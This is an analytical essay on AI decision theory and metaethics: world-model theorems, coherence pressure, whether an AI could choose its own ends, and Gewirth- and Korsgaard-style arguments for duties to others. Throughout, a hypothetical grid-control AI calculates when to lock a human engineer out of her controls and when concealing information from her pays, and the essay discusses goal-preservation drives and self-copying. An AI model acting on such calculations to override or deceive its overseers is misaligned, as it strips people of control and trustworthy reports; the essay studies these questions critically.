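The evidence is better for the predictive half of planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it.

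They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, which the agent can fully observe. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert her. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They don't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or satisfies any axioms of rationality.

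The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a circuit breaker closes successfully in some unknown share of attempts. The agent must make 100 attempts and commit beforehand to either "at least k successes" or "fewer than k". A competent agent will choose "at least k" when k is small and "fewer than k" when k is large. The value of k at which it switches is close to 100 times the probability of success, so its choices reveal what it must know about the breaker to choose well.

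The estimate P̂ that one can recover from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in estimating P is at most 0.14 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals and at most 0.014 if it can handle 1,001. An agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 1,001 subgoals would still reveal P to within about 0.04.

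Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that someone could know everything such an agent would do and still learn nothing about the transition probabilities.

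Savage's theorem also recovers an agent's beliefs from its choices, but it requires the agent's preferences to be consistent, and the beliefs it recovers may be false. The newer theorem recovers facts about the environment from the agent's competence alone. However, it shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has ends of its own, because the goal is an input. The maintenance robot would alert the engineer if given that goal, and would avoid her just as competently if given the opposite one. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which works out a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. They instead infer the model from the policy and the goal. If anything, their agent illustrates how separate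 predictions and goals can be in planning, since it can use the same predictions for whatever goal it receives.

### Pressure towards consistency

An AI could start with conflicting preferences and become more consistent over time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that money pumps and similar arguments describe an incentive for real systems to change in this way. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or more consistent agents may outcompete it.

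Her example is a digital assistant that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays a dollar more than the original price for fewer hours. If the assistant wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

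The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so an observer could always say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Grace replies that the pressure depends on what is happening inside the agent. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to move eventually.

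Omohundro expects the pressure to be unusually strong for an AI that can examine and rewrite itself. Natural selection corrects only the mistakes that harm animals in situations they meet, which is why the bird had no defence against a shiny bumper. Competitors likewise punish only the flaws they are already exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for flaws that nobody had found yet and remove them, as long as this didn't take too many resources. In the abstract of *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) describes the resulting tendencies as "drives" that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

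AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists four conditions for an AI to reform its inconsistent preferences: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become consistent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. The third condition may not hold. The AI that paid three fees to get back to supplier A liked every swap it made. It could conclude that its cycle was a mistake, or that 3 units was a fair price for three improvements, and it can't tell which from its preferences alone.

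Developers can correct an AI that can't correct itself, but they have their own reasons for doing so. If you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI pays $15 for one because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, the AI may still be consistent, as Grace points out. You would want to change it anyway, because together you could have done better. Pressure from developers therefore pushes an AI towards their preferences, and makes it consistent only to the extent that those preferences are consistent.

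Even when an AI becomes consistent, its new ordering may depend on how it got there. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to swapping a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. She expects it to settle on a rate in that range, such as twelve, rather than develop a wholly new desire, such as riding a dolphin. But a difference within the range could matter to the people on the grid. An AI that wavered between 0.8 and 0.4 as the utility of finishing late with consent could become consistent by settling on either, but it would ask residents who were 70% likely to agree only if it settled on 0.8.

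Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have quickly learned to do other things that took people that long. Her argument gives us more reason to expect an AI to have a stable ordering, particularly if it can inspect and modify itself, but it doesn't show that any given AI will.

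### What the AI decides

On this view, understanding its own workings makes an AI more likely to act on a stable preference ordering. Self-understanding lets it find conflicts among its preferences, notice where it wastes resources and correct its forecasts. It uses its existing standards to make these corrections. Omohundro also expects it to protect its ordering from change, but that claim needs a separate argument.

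The AI still decides how to treat people, in the sense that its action results from its own deliberation. But its preference ordering and beliefs determine what it decides. Omohundro says that we can predict a rational agent by looking for the action that most increases its expected utility.

In the storm example, obeying the engineer has a one-in-five chance of burning out the transformer. Suppose the AI assigns utility 1 to carrying out her order without damage, 0.95 to cutting off the industrial district with her agreement, 0.9 to cutting it off after locking her out, and 0 to burning out the transformer. Obeying then has an expected utility of 0.8, and locking her out has 0.9. The AI can also phone her first and obey unless she changes her mind. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that she will, phoning has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905, so the AI phones her. If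 it thinks the chance is 50%, phoning has an expected utility of only 0.875, so it locks her out. The AI has the same preferences in both cases, and it treats her differently only because its estimate of the chance of persuading her has changed.

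## The case that an AI that understands itself could choose its own ends

In the storm example, the AI's treatment of the engineer depended partly on a forecast and partly on the 0.9 it assigned to cutting off the district after locking her out. The AI could revise the forecast as it learned more. Several writers argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI could also revise the 0.9 and whatever larger goal it came from. They disagree about how, and most say little about what standard the AI would use to judge its goals.

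### How a goal depends on a picture of the world

Totschnig disputes the argument that an AI would never choose to change its final goal because it judges every action by that goal. He thinks this argument treats an agent's final goal as entirely separate from its understanding of the world. Today's systems seem to confirm the separation. A self-driving car that takes its passengers where they want to go could, with a different goal, knock over every stop sign in the area. Totschnig replies that the car can learn only about road traffic, so it will never learn anything that bears on the point of driving. A general intelligence, which can learn about anything including itself, would keep revising its understanding of the world, and he argues that both the meaning and the validity of its goal depend on that understanding.

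To show that the meaning of a goal can change, Totschnig borrows the example of an AI that maximises the number of paper clips. Once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip. An AI that thought it was not would have reason to stop much earlier. Its designers could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size, but Totschnig points out that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Someone who had to carry out a goal about "vital force" today, for example, would have to guess what its author would have wanted.

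The grid AI could face this problem even without a scientific revolution. Suppose its goal is to keep customers supplied, and many households later buy batteries. The AI would then have to decide whether a house running on its own battery when a line fails counts as supplied. Totschnig thinks an AI with an unfamiliar view of the world might reinterpret its goal so thoroughly that it would in effect be choosing its own goal, even if the wording never changed.

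Totschnig considers his argument about validity incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, and in his view a goal has authority only because it serves some value. The AI therefore wouldn't accept a goal just because somebody had given it one. It would look for the source of value, which philosophers have located in the objective world, in reason, in evolution and in the individual will. Totschnig argues that on any of these views we should expect the AI to change its original goal. He concludes that we needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but also can't count on having a superintelligent servant.

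The argument about meaning seems right, at least for goals in ordinary language. The argument about validity is incomplete. If the grid AI concludes that nothing justifies its concern for uninterrupted supply, the software that scores its plans will still count hours of supply unless something connects the AI's views about justification to its scores. People have such a connection, though it is unreliable, and Totschnig assumes that a general intelligence would have one too.

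On The Ethics Blog, Pär Segerdahl accepts that a goal designed for one domain, such as driving, loses its meaning outside that domain. But he suspects that Totschnig, who criticises others for imagining future AI as a present-day machine, imagines it as a human being.

Dennis, who disputes Totschnig's account of autonomy, expects AIs to change their goals for less philosophical reasons. No AI has a perfect model of the world, so an AI might take an action that unexpectedly changes its utility function. An AI that is short of time might also settle for any action that scores well enough, including one that changes its goals. These are good reasons to doubt that a final goal would last forever, but such changes would be accidental. If the grid AI corrupts its own weights while compressing its memory, for example, it will have new goals that it didn't choose.

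Dennis also objects that in all of Totschnig's cases the AI finds its own values, whereas engineers already design systems with values that people supply. One design for an autonomous weapon has a separate module that vetoes any target the laws of war forbid. A later design for robots also lets the ethical module make the planner consider new options. Dennis sees no reason in principle why such values couldn't lead an AI to adopt goals too. If people could specify the values accurately, an AI might be fully autonomous and still reliably friendly.

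### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon start from a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict superintelligence mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

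They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes hard to see. Chess programs already play far better than people but pose no threat, because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

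To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this far beyond the game would never notice that some things matter more than winning. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary" between what such a system would realise and what it wouldn't.

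The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that an AI can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that a human can, but its intelligence would make it less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means more games won, so the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, all else being equal, is false. The agent could agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but it wouldn't care.

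Häggström also imagines an AI that maximises paper clips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare these goals, and it uses its present goal. So it asks which goal would lead to more paper clips, and the answer is usually the one it already has. Being able to reconsider its goal doesn't give it a motive to change it. If it did switch because ecosystems were worthier, Häggström says, then its goal had always been to make paper clips only until it found something worthier by some further measure.

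That last step comes close to making the claim true by definition, since any goal an AI gave up would not count as final. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular. It assumes that stable final goals are possible, which they might not be if every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and obey them.

Even so, Müller and Cannon's examples fit his account well. An adult playing chess with a small child might let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. A general might give up a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier just carries out orders. The adult already cares about the child, and the general already wants to win the war. Each gives up a lesser goal for a greater one, and an AI that maximised paper clips could do that too.

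Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that comparing two utility functions requires a superior goal. They say this reply amounts to a form of relativism, which people who warn about AI should state openly and defend. That demand is fair, but it doesn't explain how an AI without a superior goal would compare the two functions.

### Values from the conditions of one's existence

In *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, the AI researcher and cognitive scientist Joscha Bach denies that preferences are a fixed starting point for ethics. Parents, for example, make themselves want whatever their children's health requires, including trips to the dentist. He agrees that what people do doesn't show what is good, so the existence of theft doesn't justify theft. But he thinks a bare preference, such as liking chocolate, doesn't show what is good either.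 In his view, what an agent should want depends on what its circumstances make possible and on how its choices would affect the future.

Bach judges a set of values by how long a game an agent can play with them. A barbarian warrior's values once helped people conquer the world, he says, but someone who adopted them today wouldn't last long. He also appeals to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can do better by cooperating.

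Suppose that in every storm the grid AI and the engineer each choose whether to share or conceal what they know. If both share, each gains 3. If only one conceals, that one gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both conceal, each gains 1. In a single storm, the AI does better by concealing, whatever the engineer does. But suppose she will stop sharing for good once the AI has deceived her, and let q be the probability that each storm will be followed by another. Always sharing then gives the AI an expected total of 3/(1 − q), while always concealing gives it 5 + q/(1 − q). Sharing is better whenever q is above one half.

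This result depends on the engineer's ability to stop sharing. If the AI could read her instruments without her permission, it would gain 5 in every storm by concealing, so a longer game would only increase its advantage. Bach's argument therefore seems stronger the more an AI needs people.

The interviewer objected that human lives are finite, so a person near the end of life might gain from betrayal. Bach replied that pleasure is only a means of projecting agency into the future, for instance through later generations. An agent could revise many of its other values on this basis if it already cared about the distant future. Otherwise, it would need a reason to start caring, which is hard to find in the facts about its circumstances.

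Bach did not think the AI systems of 2023 could question their values. He called them golems, after the clay servants of Jewish legend, because they follow whatever script people give them. He wanted researchers to build AI that could question itself and understand the conditions under which it coexists with other agents.

### Changing the evaluation itself

Michele Campolo's *free agents* post outlines how a machine might choose its own ends. The agent's world model is a network of situations joined by actions. Its evaluation gives each situation a number, and over time the agent tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. It can also perform mental actions, which store, compare and transform information in a private workspace. The agent learns from experience what these actions do and how to combine them, much as it learns to move around. Campolo calls this reasoning, and some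 of it changes the numbers the agent gives to situations.

Campolo uses a robot to illustrate the last step. For fun, its programmers give it a rule that if it ever sees yellow, it will believe yellow is the most important colour. At first this belief has no effect, because other rules determine what the robot does. But the robot also has a monitor that looks for conflicts between its actions and its beliefs about value, and rewrites the rules for action when it finds one. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes for New Year's Eve. In a free agent, the beliefs about value would come from the agent's own reasoning instead of from its programmers.

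A monitor like this would fill the gap in Totschnig's argument about validity, because it would make an agent's conclusions about value change its conduct. But the designer has to build the monitor in, and Campolo grants that one could therefore call the agent less than completely free.

The design also leaves open which conclusions the agent would reach. In another of Campolo's examples, someone asks a language model what loss function (the quantity that training minimises) would make its outputs more moral. They train a new model with the suggested function and can then repeat the process. The loss function may change each time, but the person's request for more moral outputs stays the same. One commenter objected that free agents only replace the problem of finding a safe utility function with the problem of finding a process that would learn one.

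The physicist David Deutsch doesn't think a fixed standard is necessary. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he says programmers have improved chess programs since the 1940s by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to achieve a fixed goal. An artificial general intelligence could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. "Objectives are ideas like any others," he writes, and a thinking program would create and improve them as it went along. He bases this on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses without a criterion for deciding which are true.

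This is a serious answer to Häggström. An agent with several aims could use each to criticise the others, and none would have to be permanently exempt. The grid AI might limit its concern for supply out of respect for the engineers' authority, and years later limit its deference to them for the hospital's sake. In time it might give up every aim it started with, each for a reason it accepted at the time.

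The comparison with science is less reassuring about where this would lead. An experiment can contradict a theory no matter how much a scientist likes it, but it isn't clear what could similarly show an objective to be wrong. Two AIs that start with different aims might both criticise their own aims carefully and never agree.

### What a stable ordering allows

These writers describe several ways of changing an end, and some are consistent with the view that a capable AI acts on a stable preference ordering.

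An AI might revise a goal because of other values it already has, as when the grid AI stops putting uninterrupted supply first for the sake of the region's welfare. This is consistent with a stable preference ordering, because the AI still ranks whole outcomes as it did before. The same is true of the chess-playing adult and the general, and of much of what Bach recommends, as long as the agent already cares about the long run.

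An AI can also reinterpret a vague goal while keeping a stable preference ordering. Suppose it has to cut off either 100 homes with batteries or 50 homes without, and wants as few homes as possible to lose their supply. Let r be its estimate of the probability that a home on its own battery counts as supplied. If it cuts off the 100 homes, the expected number that lose their supply is 100 × (1 − r), compared with 50 for the other option, so it cuts off the 100 whenever r is above one half. If old planning documents lead it to raise r from 0.3 to 0.8, it will reverse its choice, but only because it has changed its mind about what the goal means.

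This calculation assumes the AI could find out what "supplied" means. If the people who wrote the goal never thought about batteries, there may be nothing to find out. In that case the ordering doesn't rank the two options, and the AI has to add to it before using it to choose between them.

Without a prior standard, however, an AI would have no reason to choose one end over another. Suppose it concludes that none of its aims has any justification and looks for something else to pursue. By understanding itself, it could learn where its aims came from and that different training would have produced others, but not which to adopt. A random number or the order in which it considered the options might still determine its choice, but neither would be a reason for it. It might just as well keep its current aims, because finding no justification for them doesn't justify any alternative.

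No preference ordering guides a choice like this. The AI would have one ordering before the choice and perhaps another after it. An observer could write a single utility function that covers both, in which the AI wants supply until Tuesday and consent from Wednesday, but nobody could have used that function to predict the change. Totschnig suggests that value might come from the AI's own will, and this seems to require the same kind of choice, at least if nothing the AI already values guides its will.

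The gradual criticism that Deutsch describes is probably the most plausible way for an AI to reject its original ends for reasons of its own. Every step would have a reason behind it, yet the final ordering might have little in common with the first. Whether that happened would depend on whether some of the AI's values survived all the criticism, and nothing in the idea of general intelligence tells us that they would or wouldn't. (If some moral standard binds every agent whatever it already values, an AI could also discover that, but this needs an argument of its own.)

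### Where the choice might lead

Häggström, developing an idea from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent agent would end up obeying the same moral truths. There might also be a moderate number of possible end points, or the path might never settle. With a moderate number, designers would have to work out which end points were good and start the AI with a goal that led to one of them.

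None of these possibilities guarantees that the AI would treat people well. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, says that unease about self-governing AI is most vivid when people picture a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from humanity's. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments, such as evolutionary ones, that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They don't advocate this conclusion, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

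Deutsch says that artificial general intelligences could be as dangerous as people. He would give them full human rights and membership of an open society, and he sees no reason to think that an AI brought up among mostly decent citizens would generally choose to become an enemy of civilisation. But his evidence comes from human children, who also inherit much from their parents that an AI might lack.

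Campolo is also hopeful, and suggests that a free agent built 500 years ago, with only a little moral understanding, would have pointed out that witch-hunts were a terrible idea. Campolo also argues that free agents would be of little use to a malicious builder, who couldn't be sure the agents' goals would stay close to the builder's own. But a well-meaning builder couldn't be sure of that either.

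The grid AI could likewise raise or lower its 0.9. If it decided it had undervalued the engineer's authority and lowered the number to 0.85, it would phone her even with a 50% chance of persuading her, because phoning would be worth 0.875. If it decided it had been too deferential and raised the number to 0.93, it would lock her out even with a 70% chance of persuading her, because phoning would be worth only 0.905.

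## The case that being a rational agent brings duties to other agents

The grid AI could revise its 0.9 in either direction. Some moral philosophers think only one direction is rational, because an agent that acts for any purpose is already committed to respecting other agents. If they are right, the AI could come to respect the engineer without having a kind designer or the long future of dealing with people that Bach's argument requires. Most versions of this view depend on inferring what an agent owes others from what it needs for itself.

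### From purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made a detailed argument of this kind in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. He wanted premises that every agent must accept, whatever it happens to care about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* has a full account of the argument, which in outline runs:

1. I act for a purpose that I consider worth achieving.
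2. I can't expect to achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Other agents should therefore not interfere with my having them.
4. That amounts to saying that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

"Worth achieving" has no moral meaning here. It is meant in the sense that a burglar considers jewellery worth stealing. Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice, which violence, coercion and deception can take away. Well-being covers whatever successful action requires, from life, health and food to education and income. The grid AI's equivalents might be working servers, accurate data and instructions that nobody has secretly rewritten.

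Up to the fourth step, the agent is only looking after its own interests. The fifth step makes the claim a moral one, and this step seems sound if the AI has accepted the earlier ones. The AI can't say that it has the right because it runs the grid, since it would need freedom and well-being just as much in any other job.

Gewirth concludes that every agent should respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. It must also help those who can't secure these goods for themselves, if it can do so without a comparable loss to itself. These duties wouldn't settle what to do in the storm, because the hospital's patients have a right to well-being and the engineer has a right to control her own work. But an AI that gave her rights no weight would contradict itself.

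Gewirth claims that every rational agent must believe that agents have rights, but he doesn't claim to prove that this belief is true. His claim might be even more useful than such a proof for predicting what an AI would do, provided that the AI's beliefs about rights affect its actions.

### Needing something and being owed it

The third step is the hardest to accept. Suppose two shipwrecked swimmers reach a plank that can support only one. Each needs it to do anything else, and each will fight to keep it, but neither has to think the other is wrong to fight for it too.

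Gewirth argues that an agent who claims no right to freedom and well-being must find it acceptable to be without them, which contradicts its belief that it must have them. But a swimmer can find losing the plank unacceptable, meaning that he will do everything he can to prevent it, without believing that anyone has a duty to let him keep it.

"Others should not interfere" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that interference would be bad for the AI's purposes. If the AI applies this to every agent, it must agree that locking the engineer out would be bad for her purposes, but it can agree and still lock her out. The claim could also mean that other agents have a reason not to interfere. Applied to every agent, that would give the AI a real duty not to interfere with the engineer. But one agent's need for freedom doesn't by itself give another agent a reason to respect it.

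### A theorem to restrain machines

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's argument to protect people from artificial general intelligence, AI with at least human levels of reasoning and autonomy. Kornai hoped to bind AIs to a minimal morality in the same way that mathematical proofs limit what they can do. For example, mathematicians have proved that no one can use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, so we know that no AI can do it, however clever it is, without knowing anything about its utility function.

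Kornai estimated that safety from extinction would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he didn't think any physical barrier could be reliable enough. He said that if Gewirth's argument contained no errors, it would override the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it.

Gewirth's argument limits only what an AI can consistently believe. An inconsistent AI can still act, for example by locking a door, whereas no AI can square the circle, whatever it believes. Kornai acknowledges that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild and that people often live with it. He quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily maintaining his previous belief".

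This kind of inconsistency may not harm the AI, either. The AI with cyclic preferences paid 3 units to end up where it started, but an AI that claimed rights for itself and denied them to the engineer might just save its transformer. Kornai hoped that AIs that accepted the argument would be fitter than those that didn't, and would restrain them. He said this needed a further theorem, which he didn't have.

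He also called for a formal proof of the argument itself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) present one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. The conclusion follows from their premises, and the premises are consistent. The software showed consistency by finding a tiny hypothetical case, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the premises are true.

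To make the proof work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several premises that they consider implicit in the argument. Put informally, the main ones are:

- If an agent must regard something as good just because of what the concepts involved mean, and that thing is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Being an agent is an essential property of whatever has it. It follows that anyone who is an agent from their own perspective is also one from everybody else's.

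Freedom and well-being are good for every agent, so by the first of these premises every agent ought to have them. By the second, it ought to be possible for every agent to have them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat something as possible exactly when nobody is interfering with it, so it follows that nobody ought to interfere. (This is an odd notion of interference. If a storm made it impossible to supply the village, somebody would count as interfering with the supply.)

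The disputed step is easier to see in the formal version. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's notation, a thing is always good for some particular agent, but what ought to be the case isn't relative to anyone. The first added premise goes from what is good for an agent to what ought to be the case. They call it the weakest implicit premise they could come up with, but the swimmers can still reject it. Staying afloat is good for each of them, but it doesn't obviously follow that each of them ought, without qualification, to stay afloat.

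The premise about being an agent also assumes that AIs will recognise people as agents, and one of Kornai's main worries is that they might not. Few anglers think of an earthworm as an agent, and Kornai asks what would stop a much more capable AI from seeing us the same way. The software can't answer that question, because it checks only what follows if every agent recognises the others.

### Opting out of agency

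Christine Korsgaard, a leading constitutivist, starts her argument from what unifies an agent. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) summarises it. Instinct determines how other animals respond to hunger or fear, but a rational agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. It needs principles to answer, and by acting on them it makes itself the author of its actions rather than just a place where impulses compete.

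Korsgaard adds that a principle provides genuine reasons only if all rational agents could accept it. This leads her to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. She thinks we can't escape this requirement because we can't avoid acting.

It isn't clear, though, why a coherent agent would need principles that others could accept. The grid AI could organise everything it does around maximising hours of supply. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites a similar objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who sought to maximise suffering.

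David Enoch objects that even if being an agent involved following moral norms, this wouldn't show that anyone had a reason to follow them. The rules of chess matter only to someone who has a reason to play chess. In 2006 he imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim Korsgaard thinks agents must have. If you told it that it wasn't really acting, it could reply that it was happy "shmacting". In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch says that the norms that make something an agent might be just as arbitrary as the desires it happens to have.

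Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can't question agency from outside it, the way a chess player can leave the board and ask whether chess is worth playing. Someone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is deliberating as an agent. Ferrero accepts that there could be beings with no interest in reasons, but says they couldn't take part in the argument. If one of them made the sounds of Enoch's objection, it would be like a parrot taught to recite it.

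This is a good reply to a philosopher who claims to be indifferent to agency, but it is less useful against a machine. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them, which is much more than comparing plans by their predicted results. A planner without that capacity would have no standing to object to Korsgaard, but this would not protect the engineer, because the planner could still lock her out.

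Ferrero saw no reason to expect that such beings would behave much like agents, except by coincidence. Artificial intelligence is a reason to expect it, because developers train systems to make plans and to write the kinds of arguments that people write. A machine could therefore closely resemble an agent without responding to reasons as Ferrero's agents do.

Ferrero's reply also leaves open what the norms of agency are, and he doesn't try to derive moral ones. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics calls the difficulty a "thin basis". If agency means only acting for reasons, it may be inescapable, but it is hard to derive moral duties from it. A richer idea of agency might yield duties, but then we can ask again why anyone should be that kind of agent. Some constitutivists appeal to features that human agents can't escape, such as our bodies, psychology and culture. Norms based on those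 features might bind the engineer but not the AI.

### Copies and powerful agents

An AI might be much harder to hurt than a person, which would weaken an argument from mutual restraint but not Gewirth's. In his argument, the AI is supposed to claim a right to freedom and well-being because it needs them, even if nobody is likely to take them away. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof requires only that every agent could conceivably lack them, because in their logic nothing unavoidable can be obligatory. Even the most powerful AI on Earth could lack them if it lost its electricity supply.

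But if the third step fails, it may look convincing because people fear one another. People who can hurt one another have good reason to agree not to, and to treat the agreement as a matter of rights. An AI with nothing to fear from the engineer wouldn't have that reason.

Copying causes a different problem. Petersen quotes Bostrom's observation that software agents able to duplicate themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as their goals continue. Suppose ten copies of the grid AI share one goal and the engineer deletes one of them. The other nine keep the power on. The deleted copy's goal required some agent to be free and able to act, but not that copy in particular. Kornai similarly notes that a loose coalition of AIs might deny that there was any single "I" from which Gewirth's argument could start.

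An AI that generalised from its own case might conclude that it owed the engineer only the continuation of her projects, which somebody else could take over. Gewirth could answer that the engineer can't be copied, so she needs her own life and freedom to achieve anything. This seems right, but the difference could matter to the AI only if it already accepted that her needs give it duties.

Petersen thinks that copying could make an AI more ethical. He begins with an AI whose goal is too complex to program in advance, so it must learn its goal. By Häggström's reasoning, any standard it used to judge candidate goals would be its real goal. Petersen's solution is for the AI to seek coherence by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision.

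An agent also has to be coherent over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense is working against her future self, and a coherent agent would have to cooperate with its future selves.

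Petersen argues that, for software, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that continues the same goal. A coherent AI would therefore treat its successors' pursuit of the goal much like its own. It would also see itself as continuing the goals of its human designers, whose goals are connected with those of other people. It would end up looking for a goal that fitted as well as possible with everyone's, and Petersen says this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

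The backward step seems the weakest. A daughter may learn that her parents raised her to take over the family business and still become a musician. Their intention helps explain her upbringing, but it doesn't make their goal hers. Two things can also be very different without a sharp line between them, as day and night are. The ten copies of the grid AI have a reason to cooperate with each other because they share a goal, but the engineer may not share it.

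Petersen offers the argument as devil's advocate, and puts the chance that superintelligent AIs would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. His argument needs all its claims to be true, and even six independent claims that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for an AI with a goal simple enough to program exactly, and says we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal is possible.

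### Whether moral knowledge would be enough

An AI might also learn how to treat people by discovering moral facts, without deriving them from its own agency. Dung discusses an argument from Häggström with three premises. The first is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that an intelligent enough agent can know them. The third is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

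In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung says realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual figure is probably lower.

Dung's main reply doesn't require rejecting any of the premises. It uses the example of an amoralist, someone who gives excellent ethical advice and perhaps teaches moral philosophy, but feels no motivation to follow that advice. Internalists allow that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who declares "I ought to keep my promise" isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would say the same about an AI that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, so internalism doesn't rule out such an AI.

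On the internalist view, amoralists don't make genuine moral judgements because they lack the motivation, and Dung argues that this has nothing to do with intelligence. A superintelligence could therefore fail to make such judgements even if it were better than us at everything else. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh them. The grid AI could then be somewhat motivated to leave the engineer in charge and still lock her out.

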